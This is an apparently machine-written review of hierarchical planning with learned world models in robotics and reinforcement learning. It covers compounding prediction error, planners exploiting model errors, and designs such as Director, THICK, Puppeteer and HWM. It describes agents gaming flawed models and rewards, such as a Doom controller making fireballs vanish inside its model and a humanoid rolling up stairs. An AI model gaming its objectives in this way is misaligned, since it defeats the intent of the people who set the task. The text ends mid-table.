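# Subgoal planning with a faulty world model: does abstraction limit model exploitation?

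## World models, planning, and the two ways a wrong model does harm

Hierarchical planning with a world model is a method for guiding a robot, or an agent in a simulation, through a long task. The world model is a learned program that predicts the results of the agent's actions. A planner uses those predictions to choose a few intermediate goals, and a second planner or controller works out the movements between them. Researchers developed the method partly to address a well-known weakness of planning with learned predictions, which is that a plan can look excellent in prediction and fail when the agent carries it out. Such failures have two causes, and a method that helps with one may do little for the other.

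### Agents, world models and plans

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment step by step. At each step the environment is in some *state* (for a robot arm, its joint angles and the positions of the objects within reach). The agent takes an *action*, the state changes, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the step. The aim is a high total reward over time. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for each state. Many recent planners use no explicit reward. They are given a picture of the desired end state, and a plan's cost is the distance between that picture and the plan's final state.

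A *world model* is a learned predictor of the state that follows an action, and some world models also predict the reward. Since an agent usually has camera images rather than exact states, an encoder first compresses each image into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and the model predicts the next latent state instead of the next image. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training. Given a recorded image and action, the model predicts the next latent state, and training reduces the squared distance between that prediction and the encoding of the image that actually came next. To predict further ahead, the model uses each prediction as the input for the next, producing a chain of predictions called a *rollout*.

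An agent can use the model in two ways. One is to search for a plan at the moment of decision, usually with the *cross-entropy method* (CEM). *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) gives typical settings. The planner starts from a bell curve over action sequences, centred on zero, and draws 300 sequences from it. The world model simulates each one, which yields a predicted cost. The planner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest cost, refits the bell curve to them and draws 300 more. After fifteen rounds, the agent executes the first action of the best sequence.

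It then observes the state it has reached and plans again. This cycle of planning ahead, executing only the first part of the plan, observing and replanning is called *model predictive control* (MPC). The observation matters because it replaces the model's prediction of the current state with a measurement. A *flat planner* searches in this way at a single timescale over *primitive actions*, the smallest commands the agent can issue.

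The other use is during training, when the world model replaces the environment and a policy is trained on rollouts, or "imagined" experience, until it scores well in the model. The policy then acts without any search, as in the Dreamer family of agents. Both uses optimise behaviour for a good predicted score, and one of the two causes of failure arises from this optimisation.

### Compounding error and model exploitation

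*Compounding error* is the growth of prediction error when a model runs on its own predictions. A slightly wrong first prediction gives the second one a slightly wrong starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a long rollout can multiply small errors very quickly unless the learned dynamics pull nearby states together. Compounding error doesn't require optimisation. If the model is given the exact actions of a human demonstrator, its predictions will still drift away from the recording.

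*Model exploitation* requires an optimiser. It occurs when a planner or a policy settles on behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. CEM ranks thousands of candidates by predicted cost. Some have low predicted cost because they are good and others because the model underestimates their cost, and the search keeps both kinds. The more candidates it ranks, the more the winner's score tends to depend on the model's errors. This can happen with a single prediction step, before any errors accumulate.

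*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) offers a formal version. Let J(π) be the total reward a policy π can expect in reality, with later rewards discounted, and let Ĵ(π) be the total it can expect in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In words, the model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that this is nearly unavoidable. Once the available policies include a continuous range, every model gets at least one pair wrong unless it ranks all policies correctly or ranks them all as equal. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not help. However, the theorem covers only finite sets of states and actions, counts reversals of any size, and does not establish whether a given search will ever select one. The paper also shows that large reversals cannot occur if the planning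 horizon is short enough given the model's accuracy.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward. The agent actually obtains the score, but the score measures the wrong thing.

### Telling the two apart

One can distinguish the two harms by comparing the model's error on recorded actions with its error on actions the planner chose, over the same number of prediction steps. If error on recorded actions grows with rollout length, it is compounding. Much larger errors on the planner's actions than on recorded actions at the same length suggest exploitation.

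Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, made this comparison on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. Their model predicts the outcome of a whole chunk of movements in one jump, and they chained two jumps. With recorded inputs, the error on the second jump was 0.104 when the model started from the true intermediate state and 0.216 when it started from its own prediction. This increase is compounding error, since no planner was involved. On the first jump, where no error had yet accumulated, the error was 0.081 with recorded inputs and 0.347 with inputs chosen by CEM.

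The second contrast is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. Caselli and colleagues ran it offline, without executing the plans, so the 0.347 presumably measures distance from the recorded waypoint, and a planner that had found a different but good route would also score badly. Models also do worse outside their *data support*, the region of states and actions that the training data covers, even when actions are picked at random rather than by an optimiser. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured a model's error and found that it rose as the policy moved away from the one that had collected the data, though more slowly when there was more data.

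Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, came close to isolating the effect of search effort. They executed CEM's plan in the simulator after every round of search, keeping the starting points and plan length the same. On Wall, where the task is to get through a door between two rooms, the success rate over 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. Longer rollouts cannot explain the drop in success, because plan length was fixed. The model's predicted cost was also no real guide to which plans would fail, since it separated failed plans from successful ones about as well as chance.

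Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failures to a flaw in the training data. The images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action, while the stored positions recorded only one. The model learned both rates, and its error on held-out recordings was unremarkable. CEM then chose overly large actions that exploited the mismatch. With the original model, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier round had solved. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions cut that share to 5%.

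Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan lost between 14% and 68% of the problems already solved, and in the other six it lost at most 8%. Eleven months earlier, Agrawal and colleagues had reported that CEM seemed fairly robust. They subtracted the predicted distance to the goal from the true one and found that this gap grew when a planner followed the model's gradients (the direction in which small changes to the actions lower the predicted cost) but stayed near zero for CEM. They took that measurement on a maze task with DINO-WM, a world model built on a pretrained image encoder. When Tian and colleagues ran CEM on the same pairing, it lost none of its 50 solved problems, so the two results agree on that maze, but the finding does not extend to CEM in general. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds another benign case, a simulated two-link pendulum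 on which predicted and actual returns stayed close, probably because the horizon was short and the planner replanned at every step.

A low average error on recordings can't replace this testing, because planning depends on identifying the best option, and average error is a poor guide to that. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) started many candidate plans from the same state and split the prediction error into a part common to all candidates and a part that differed between them. The common part dominated in 14 of 16 pairings of model and task. In six of those 14, however, repairing only the differing part ranked the candidates better than repairing only the common part, even though it left more total error. The pattern is not universal, since repairing the common part worked better in a separate experiment with another model on two tasks.

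### The monsters that never fired

The classic example of exploitation comes from the other use of a model, training a policy on imagined experience. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 episodes of random play in a scenario from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a world model on the recordings and then trained a small controller entirely inside the model. In early runs the controller found a trick that does not exist in the real game. Moving in a certain way kept the monsters from shooting at all in some episodes, and when a fireball did begin to form, the right movement made it disappear.

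Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons why the controller could exploit the model. Its behaviour led to states far from the training data, where the model was wrong. It could also read the model's internal memory, which is like playing a game with access to the game engine's state. Their remedy was to raise a "temperature" setting that makes the model's predictions more random, so that its errors are harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived 918 steps on average in the model and 1,092 in the real game, where 750 counts as solving the task. At 0.1, it scored 2,086 in the model and 193 in the game, slightly worse than random play.

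At the low temperature behind those last two numbers, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so any controller would have survived in the model. The result isn't a pure case of exploitation, because the model was wrong for every policy and the optimiser didn't have to find one that took advantage of the model's errors.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) still retells the episode. Training policies inside learned models has since become routine, and researchers have developed "conservative" methods to keep policies near their data. But the exploit still occurs, even without the trained controller that read the model's memory in the original case. Tian and colleagues tested planners that only search over actions, and more than half of them showed it.

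### Defences that need no hierarchy

Flat planners and policies already have several protections against model exploitation. The most common is to keep rollouts short. Janner and colleagues started many brief rollouts from states in the recorded data, rather than a few long ones from the beginning of the task, so that errors had little time to compound. A second protection is to train several models, called an *ensemble*, on the same experience. Disagreement between the models suggests that the data is thin, so a planner can penalize plans on which they disagree. Janner and colleagues found that short rollouts and an ensemble together were enough to prevent exploitation in their experiments.

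Uncertainty estimates are not always enough to protect a planner from a faulty model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites work in which the estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. On Wall, Tian and colleagues gave CEM a penalty for disagreement among five models, and success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.82 for a model with corrected data. Part of the shortfall may be that models trained on the same faulty labels can make the same errors and so agree. Success reached 0.76 with a different check, in which a small network inferred the actions from the predicted states and the planner penalised plans whose actions did not match. Replanning also helps, though less on some tasks. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a block, it raised plain CEM's success from 0.64 to 0.70.

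Short rollouts may also be less necessary than they were. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for keeping long rollouts consistent with the real environment. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), errors exploded in 16 of 18 test settings without layer normalisation and in none with it. Layer normalisation is a standard way of keeping the numbers inside a network in a stable range. If flat models stay accurate for longer, any advantage that hierarchy has from shortening rollouts shrinks.

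### Subgoals, and the claim in dispute

A hierarchical planner has two levels. The *high level* chooses *subgoals*, which are intermediate states (or sets of states) for the agent to reach on the way to the final goal. The *low level* chooses the primitive actions that get there. A subgoal is *feasible* if the low level can actually reach it from the current state in the time allowed. The high level often has its own *high-level model*, which predicts the result of many primitive steps in one jump so that the planner can look far ahead with less computation.

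Such a model needs a compact description of what happens during the jump. This can be a *macro-action*, a compressed code for a chunk of primitive actions, such as a few numbers that stand for several seconds of arm movements. It can also be a *skill* (called an option in older literature), a low-level policy that runs for several steps and reacts to what it observes. A skill can respond when something goes wrong partway through, for example if an object slips, which a fixed chunk of movements cannot do.

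*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from a group at Meta and several universities, argues that breaking long tasks into shorter pieces reduces both compounding prediction errors and the number of possible action sequences, which grows exponentially with the horizon. On Push-T with goals 75 steps away, adding a high level of planning raised success from 17% to 61%, but success rates alone do not show which problem the hierarchy solved. The paper's argument concerns compounding error and the size of the search, not *exploitation*. It is plausible that hierarchy also limits exploitation, since a smaller space of plans might contain fewer that exploit the model's errors, but that claim needs separate evidence.

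*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) is more sceptical. It grants that a few abstract commitments are easier to search than many primitive actions, provided the agent can carry out each one. It calls a subgoal the agent can't carry out "a model-induced fiction". The main concern is that planning inside a learned model "actively searches for model errors". Hierarchy shortens rollouts and gives the agent natural points at which to replan, but it makes this problem worse if nobody has checked the high-level jumps against real executions. The paper concludes that world models move the risk in planning into representation, memory and calibration rather than removing it.

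That conclusion is about world models in general, and the roadmap argues for it without experiments of its own. In subgoal planning, a high level that searches over macro-actions is an optimiser working on a learned model, and the errors it can exploit are those of the high-level model, the kind that Caselli and colleagues tested.

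## How subgoal planners are built

Most subgoal planners repeat a similar cycle of decisions. They differ in which parts of the cycle are learned and from what data, which determines where in the cycle a wrong prediction can arise.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose a robot arm has a picture of the goal, which shows a cup in a new place. A generic two-level planner then works in six steps.

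1. An encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into latent states, z and z_g. Researchers train the encoder on recorded images or borrow one from a general image model.

2. The high level draws many short sequences of macro-actions, and the high-level model F₂ predicts the state at the end of each. The planner keeps the sequence l₁, …, l_H with the smallest distance ‖F₂(l₁, …, l_H; z) − z_g‖. The training data for F₂ are recordings cut into longer pieces. An action encoder compresses the primitive actions between two waypoints into a macro-action, and F₂ learns to predict the later waypoint from the earlier one and that code.

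3. The high level passes down the first predicted state, g = F₂(l₁; z), as the subgoal. It does not pass down the macro-action, so the low level is free to reach g by other movements.

4. The low level searches over primitive actions with a one-step model F₁ and keeps the sequence a₁, …, a_h with the smallest distance ‖F₁(a₁, …, a_h; z) − g‖. F₁ can learn from the same recordings, taken in short steps.

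5. The agent executes the first few of these actions.

6. The agent takes a new image, encodes it and plans again, either at both levels or only at the lower one.

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* follows this cycle closely. Replanning leaves F₁ and F₂ unchanged, so if F₂ is wrong about a macro-action, the next search may choose that macro-action again. The low-level search is a second optimiser, which can exploit errors in F₁. Both searches measure success by distance in a learned latent space, where a state can be close to the goal but still many actions away from it.

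*WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes the search in H-JEPA, a four-level planner in which one predicted step covers 5, 10, 20 or 40 environment steps, depending on the level. Each subgoal goes to the level below, which plans two of its own, shorter steps to reach it. The agent executes ten primitive steps before replanning. Each level starts with 25 to 800 candidate sequences and improves them over 30 to 90 rounds using its model's gradients. A single decision therefore involves four searches through four learned models. Gradient-based search performed worse than CEM in the maze test by Agrawal and colleagues.

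### Four places for an error to enter

In some designs, a *manager* policy that sets goals and a *worker* policy that pursues them both learn inside one world model, which predicts a single primitive step at a time. The two levels can't disagree about the dynamics, but a mistake in the model affects both. *SCOPE* (2025), a method for text environments, comes close to this design. It builds the manager's model by running the worker's policy inside the worker's world model. It also uses such runs to test whether the worker can achieve a proposed subgoal within a set number of steps, so errors in the worker's model can make the test unreliable.

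Other designs stack several models, each predicting over a longer interval than the one below it. The six-step cycle is one of these designs. Errors can enter at any level. The levels can also be mismatched, with the high-level model predicting a state that the low level cannot reach.

A planner can instead use a model that predicts the outcomes of whole skills. In *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a simulated robot rearranges blocks, and each prediction covers one complete skill, from one scene at rest to the next. The planner compares sequences of skills, executes the first skill of the chosen sequence and replans from the newly observed scene. *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026) predicts the results of many pretrained policies over a range of horizons. A skill that reacts to real observations needs no low-level model while it runs, so model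 errors affect the plan mainly through the skill's predicted outcome. In *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024), Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris worked out what an abstract state must preserve so that plans made with a given set of skills lose only a bounded amount of value in the original environment.

The remaining family avoids predicting what happens between subgoals. The planner proposes a chain or graph of intermediate states and scores each link with a learned estimate of reachability. An early example, *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019), combines planning over latent subgoals with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to reach nearby goals. If the reachability estimate is too optimistic, the planner will favor links that score as easy but are impossible, just as it would favor a plan whose outcome a world model overestimates.

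| Family | High-level model | Low-level controller | Interface | Source of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two policies in one shared model | None of its own; the manager learns in the one-step model | A policy that pursues a given goal | A goal state | The agent's own experience, and rollouts imagined from it |
| Stack of models at different timescales | Predicts the state after a longer jump | Usually a search with a one-step model | A predicted state, used as the subgoal | Recordings or the agent's own experience, cut into short and long pieces |
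| Model of what skills achieve | Predicts the state that results from a skill | The skills, often trained beforehand | The choice of skill | Demonstrations for the skills; executions of the skills for the model |
| Chain or graph of subgoals | Estimates whether one state is reachable from another | A policy that reaches nearby goals | The next state in the chain | Attempts to reach goals |

### Director: two policies in one model

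*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduced Director, the main example of the shared-model design. Its world model compresses camera images into a state of 1,024 numbers and predicts the next state and reward, one primitive step at a time. The model trains on a *replay buffer*, a store of the agent's past experience that grows as the agent acts.

The manager sets a new goal every eight steps, and the worker picks a primitive action at every step. A goal is a state of the world model, so choosing one directly would mean choosing 1,024 continuous numbers. Director narrows this choice with a *goal autoencoder*, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses a state into a code of eight symbols, each with eight possible values, and the decoder reconstructs the state from the code. The manager picks one of the 8⁸ (about 17 million) possible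 codes, and the decoder expands it into a goal. Because the autoencoder trains on states from the replay buffer, its codes tend to describe situations the agent has encountered, but some combinations of symbols may expand into states the worker can't reach.

The two policies earn different rewards. With goal g and next state s, the worker receives

r = (g/m) · (s/m), where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖.

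The worker's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors if they have the same length, and it shrinks when one is longer than the other. The worker therefore has to match both the direction and the length of the goal. In the standard version, it receives no reward for the task. The manager receives the task reward plus an exploration bonus with a tenth of the weight. The bonus is the autoencoder's squared error in reconstructing the state the agent has reached, which is large for unfamiliar states.

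The manager and worker both train on imagined rollouts of 16 primitive steps. For the manager, Director keeps every eighth state and adds up the rewards in between, so a rollout contains two choices of goal. For the worker, it splits the rollout wherever the goal changes. Learned value functions estimate the rewards after the rollout ends. The manager chooses less often than the worker, but the model still makes eight consecutive predictions for each of the manager's choices, so Director does not reduce compounding error by taking fewer prediction steps.

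Like Dreamer, Director optimises against its world model only during training, so that is when either of its policies could learn to exploit an error. Director has a natural remedy, because the agent keeps acting in the real environment while it learns. If a policy relies on something that happens only in the model, the attempt fails in the real environment and the failure enters the replay buffer.

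Hafner and colleagues tested Director on two sets of tasks with very rare rewards. In the first, the agent controlled the joints of a four-legged robot and had to find its way through a maze using a first-person camera. It received a reward only while the robot touched the target. Director learned to reach the target in all four mazes, while the flat agent Dreamer managed only the smallest. Plan2Explore, a flat agent with an exploration bonus, often flipped the robot over. In the second set, called Pin Pad, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order. Director succeeded with three, four, five and six pads, whereas Plan2Explore struggled with five and failed with six.

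Director learned a wide range of tasks on standard benchmarks, including 55 Atari games and 20 visual control tasks, with a worker that only pursued goals. It matched Dreamer when the worker also received some task reward. The goals can be inspected because the world model can turn them into images. In Pong, the manager's goal was a scoreboard with a higher score. The manager often chose goals much further than eight steps away, so a goal can be useful to Director as a direction to move in, even if the worker doesn't reach it before the next goal replaces it.

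Exploration explains at least part of these results, so they are not evidence that Director exploits its model less. When Hafner and colleagues removed the manager's exploration bonus, the agent no longer learned the maze task. They left the reasons for Director's success partly open for later work. In *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024) largely removed the need to explore in Pin Pad by filling every agent's replay buffer with a million steps of exploratory behaviour before training. Director no longer outperformed Dreamer, and Gumbsch and colleagues suggested that its earlier lead had come from better exploration.

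Gumbsch and colleagues also found that in MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles on a grid, Director did well at finding a key to open a door but failed at the other tasks. They traced these failures partly to a lack of variety in early experience. Director learned more slowly when the agent, key and exit always started in the same places, and it failed in a small corridor where most views looked alike. They also suspected that the goal code may drop facts the current image doesn't show, such as whether the agent has already picked up an item, but they did not isolate this cause.

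### THICK: predicting the next important change

Gumbsch and colleagues' own method, THICK, belongs with the stacked models. Its high level predicts the next moment at which something important changes, such as when the agent picks up a key or a robot's hand closes on a door handle, so its steps vary in length.

To find these moments, THICK gives the low-level model an extra memory of 16 numbers, called the *context*. At each step a learned gate determines how much of the context to overwrite, and training penalizes the model whenever the gate opens. To keep the model from avoiding the penalty by never updating the context, THICK also requires it to make rougher predictions using the context but not its main memory. The context therefore has to carry useful information but changes only occasionally. In four MiniHack tasks, it changed at 89% to 97% of the moments that Gumbsch and colleagues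 had picked out as crucial, such as just before the agent picked up an item.

The high-level model learns from the same sequences. For every time step, it learns to predict the state and primitive action immediately before the next context change, as well as the time elapsed and the reward collected until then. Several outcomes may be possible, so the model also takes a high-level action as input. This action is one of only three or five categories, which the model learns from the changes that actually followed. In one task, different categories came to represent grasping a ball and pushing it.

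To look further ahead, THICK feeds the predicted state and action into the low-level model to compute the new context, then applies the high-level model again. An error in either model therefore affects the starting point of the next jump, but a long task needs far fewer jumps than primitive steps.

Gumbsch and colleagues put these predictions to two uses. THICK Dreamer keeps a single flat policy and has no subgoals. The high-level model only helps to estimate how much reward will follow from a state:

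V = 0.9 · V_short + 0.1 · V_long.

V_short comes from an ordinary rollout and V_long from a jump to the next context change. The jump propagates value from a distant reward back to earlier states faster, which helps when rewards are rare.

THICK PlaNet, by contrast, does plan with subgoals. Its high level uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible choices and runs more simulations on the promising branches. The predicted state before the first context change becomes the subgoal. At the low level, CEM searches for 12 primitive actions that maximise predicted reward plus a small bonus, weighted at 0.025, for similarity to the subgoal. The planner picks a new subgoal only when the context changes. Replanning at every step gave about the same returns in a door-opening task but took more computation.

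In MiniHack, THICK Dreamer matched or outperformed Dreamer on every task. Its lead tended to grow with the length of the corridor the agent had to cross, until the corridor was so long that most runs of either agent never found the reward. In Pin Pad with five pads, given a million steps of exploration data, THICK Dreamer needed another 340,000 steps to reach a high score, while Dreamer needed 590,000. The test of THICK PlaNet was harder because its models learned only from a fixed set of a million recorded steps with a simulated robot arm. THICK PlaNet did no better than flat PlaNet when the task was short and the reward frequent, but it earned higher returns when the reward was rare or the task was long. Gumbsch and colleagues tried enlarging the flat model in one task, and this did not produce the same gain.

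In both uses the high-level model has little direct weight, contributing 10% of the value estimate in one and a small bonus in the other. Increasing the 10% to an equal mix of short and long estimates hindered learning, and a much larger subgoal bonus could leave the robot stuck at a subgoal. These results are consistent with the high-level model being useful as a rough guide but too inaccurate to follow closely. They do not establish model exploitation, since a large enough bonus for being near a subgoal would encourage the robot to stay there even if every prediction were right.

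### Puppeteer: a hierarchy without longer steps

*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (Hansen et al., 2024) presents Puppeteer, a two-level controller for a simulated humanoid with 56 controllable joints. The low-level world model learns to imitate 836 clips of recorded human movement and is then frozen. For each new task, a second world model learns to command the low level by setting target positions for the head, hands and feet. Both levels plan by searching in their models. In the experiments they also act at the same frequency, so a high-level step covers no more time than a low-level one and Puppeteer has no temporal abstraction.

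The hierarchy changes the range of behaviour. Puppeteer scored about as well as a flat planner of the same type on seven of eight tasks. On the eighth, climbing stairs, the flat planner scored higher by rolling up the stairs. In a comparison with 46 participants, no response rated the flat planner's movements as more natural, and 4% rated the two as equally natural. The rolling is reward hacking rather than model exploitation, since the humanoid did move forward faster. Still, the example shows that a low level trained on a particular kind of data can keep a high-level optimiser away from strange solutions without shortening any rollout.

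Unlike many stacked designs, Puppeteer trains its high-level model on commands that the frozen low level has actually tried to carry out, so the training data include the low level's mistakes. This partly addresses the warning in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* about abstract predictions that nobody has calibrated against real executions.

### What newer designs changed

Director, THICK and Puppeteer date from 2022 to 2024, and variants continue to appear. *MRS* (2025) keeps Director's manager and worker but changes the manager's objective. Much of the work in 2026, however, has moved to planners that learn from recordings without any reward and search for a plan when given an image of the goal. THICK PlaNet already searched with models trained on fixed data, but those models also learned to predict a task reward. The newer planners can take on a new goal without retraining, but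 they lose Director's remedy. If the search exploits an error, the failed attempt does not normally become training data, so the same error remains at the next decision.

The design of the high level has also changed. *H-JEPA* (2026) gives each level its own latent space, derived from the one below, so that higher levels can leave out detail. Among the earlier methods in its comparison, THICK keeps fast and slow information in one latent space, Puppeteer relies on hand-designed commands, and SPlaTES uses a separate low-dimensional summary of the state. Caselli and colleagues made a smaller change, adding a high-level model to an existing flat planner and keeping the planner's own parts frozen, which makes it easier to see what the extra level contributes.

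Other researchers have focused on what the planner searches over. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) compares searching over raw actions with searching over learned "skills", using the same CEM planner. These skills appear to be codes for chunks of movement, which makes them closer to macro-actions in the sense used here. Across three world models and four tasks, success fell more slowly with distance to the goal when the planner searched over skills. The method aims to match the skill codes to the distribution CEM samples from, so that a random sample is more likely to be a meaningful input to the model.

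*Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (Xiang and Liu, 2026) replaced the high-level search with a small trained network. It kept the models from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* frozen, and the network produced the high-level model's input from the current state and the goal. During training, the predicted intermediate states had to match recorded ones and the last had to approach the goal. Average success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated benchmarks and stayed level on a fourth. Finding a subgoal took less than a hundredth of the time. Because the high-level model was the same in both conditions, the gain must come from the way the planner used it. Success rates alone can't show whether the old search was exploiting the model's errors or simply missing good macro-actions that the model would have judged correctly.

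## Planning in longer jumps to reduce accumulated prediction error

A high-level model can predict the state ten or fifty primitive steps ahead in a single jump. A long plan then needs fewer predictions in a row, which is the usual argument for why hierarchy reduces compounding error. However, predicting ten steps at once is harder than predicting one, and the larger error of each jump may cancel the benefit of making fewer predictions. A standard bound shows how accurate the jumps have to be.

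### How accurate a jump has to be

Suppose a model predicts the outcome of a fixed sequence of actions. Let E(t) be the distance between the predicted state and the true state after t steps, with E(0) = 0. The next error has two sources. The model makes an error of at most e even when it starts from the correct state. It also starts from a state that is already wrong by E(t), and it can magnify that difference by a factor of up to L. Together,

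E(t + 1) ≤ L · E(t) + e.

Applying this H times gives

E(H) ≤ e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = e · (L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of the bound that compares probability distributions over states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the constants depend on how one measures distance, but the growth factor L matters more. If L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with H. If L is exactly 1, the bound is H · e. If L is below 1, the bound never exceeds e/(1 − L) however long the plan is, so a hierarchy has less accumulated error to remove.

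Now take a model that jumps k steps at a time, with an error of at most e_k per jump. It needs H/k jumps. If each jump magnifies an existing error as much as k single steps would, by L^k, the same argument gives a bound of

e_k · (L^H − 1)/(L^k − 1).

The term L^H − 1 appears in both bounds, so it cancels when one compares them. The jump model has the lower bound exactly when

e_k < e · (L^k − 1)/(L − 1).

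The right-hand side is the bound for k chained steps. By this measure, the jump model is better only if one jump is more accurate than k chained steps. Task length changes the size of the difference between the models, but not which one is better. Making fewer predictions doesn't help by itself, because each jump magnifies earlier errors more than a single step does.

For example, let L = 1.05, e = 0.01 and H = 50. Since 1.05^50 is about 11.47, the bound for the flat model is about 2.09. With k = 10, the break-even error for one jump is about 0.126. A jump model with an error of 0.05 per jump has a bound of about 0.83 after five jumps, which is about 40% of the flat bound. With an error of 0.2 per jump, the bound is about 3.33, which is above the flat model's.

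These figures are upper bounds. Real errors can partly cancel, so the model with the lower bound may be the less accurate one. The condition also depends on the assumed growth factor. In the example, ten single steps magnify an error by up to 1.63. If a jump magnified it by only 1.4, the break-even error would rise to about 0.19, and a jump somewhat less accurate than ten chained steps would still give the lower error bound.

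### Earlier work on direct prediction

The question of whether one long jump can be more accurate than a chain of short steps predates hierarchical world models. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a separate function for each distance ahead, from one step to H. Each function takes the real starting state and the whole sequence of actions, and predicts the resulting state directly. A one-step model has to use its own predictions as inputs, and these soon include states that could never occur in the environment and that its training did not cover.

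Asadi and colleagues bounded the error in a policy's predicted total reward in a deterministic environment. With H = 8, the bound is 28C₁ + 28C₂ for the one-step model and 7C₁ + 28C₂ for the direct model, where C₁ covers training error and limited data, and C₂ covers the added difficulty of learning from longer action sequences. C₁ is typically larger than C₂. In three small control tasks (Cart Pole, Acrobot and Lunar Lander), agents that learned with the direct model did as well as or better than agents that learned with the one-step model, averaged over 100 runs. The direct model was also more accurate at longer distances.

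Predicting the result of a long jump directly can, in principle, be at least as accurate as chaining short predictions, because every chained model has an equivalent direct model, while many direct models have no equivalent chain. *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models* (2026) proves that, for models whose predictions respond linearly to small corrections of a proposed plan, the best direct model has a squared error no larger than that of the best chained model. The theorem compares the best possible models of each kind, and a model trained on limited data may be much less accurate.

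In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed how limited data affects prediction in linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the action and random noise. They compared a one-step model applied repeatedly, the same kind of model trained on its error over all H steps, and a direct model with separate weights for every distance ahead. When the measurements contain the full state, the one-step model uses the data most efficiently and the direct model least efficiently, because the direct model has more weights to learn. The gap between the one-step and direct models widens as H grows.

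The ranking reverses when the measurements leave out part of the state. This causes an error that more data can't remove, and that error is never larger for the direct model than for the other two. In one example, a system's disturbances die away at a rate of 0.9 per step, but the one-step model learns a rate of 0.99 because it is trained on noisy measurements of only one of the two variables. Applying the model repeatedly then carries this mistake forward at every step. Somalwar and colleagues found similar trade-offs when they used the predictors to control the system.

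Planning from camera images is probably closer to the second case, since a single image shows neither speeds nor hidden objects. But neural networks aren't linear, and the direct predictors in these studies receive every primitive action, whereas a high-level model usually receives a macro-action, which may leave out details of the movement that affect where it ends.

### HWM: one jump against sixteen steps

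*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* uses recordings of real robots to compare predicting in one long jump with predicting through a chain of shorter steps. Its method, HWM, trains both models of the six-step cycle in one latent space. It also trains the action encoder on the high-level model's error in predicting the next waypoint, so the macro-action tends to keep information that helps predict that waypoint.

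Waypoint spacing and macro-action size differ between tasks. For a Franka robot arm, each training example has three waypoints from a segment of up to four seconds, with the middle one at a random time. Each macro-action has four numbers. Push-T uses five waypoints over 25 to 70 steps. Mazes use a waypoint every ten steps, and each macro-action has eight numbers.

HWM plans from the top down and replans as it goes. On the Franka arm, both levels replan after every step. The high level draws 3,000 sequences of two macro-actions in each of 15 rounds. The low level then searches for two primitive actions that lead towards the first predicted waypoint. The flat planner in the comparison searches over six primitive actions at once.

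Unlike primitive actions, which have physical limits, macro-actions are learned codes with no natural scale. HWM therefore keeps the last 4,096 macro-actions from training. The high-level search starts from their mean and spread, and in every round HWM clips each number in a candidate to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles. These steps are meant to keep the search where the high-level model has training data, which is a safeguard against exploitation separate from the longer jumps. The safeguard is incomplete because it limits each number separately, so the search can still combine ordinary values in a way that never occurred in training.

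The prediction test used held-out recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot-arm data. Both models received the recorded actions and predicted the latent state up to two seconds later. The low-level model needed up to 16 chained steps, while the high-level model made one jump. The low-level model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the high-level model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds.

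This is close to a direct check of the break-even condition, which holds on these recordings for jumps of 1.5 to 2 seconds and fails for jumps of a second or less. The low-level model was a reasonably strong baseline, since its training included rollouts on its own predictions as well as single steps. However, the test involved only one jump, and the planner on the Franka arm chains two.

### HWM's success rates

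HWM also did better than flat planning on the robot arm, in Push-T and in mazes. Both used the same kind of low-level world model in each case.

| Task | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|
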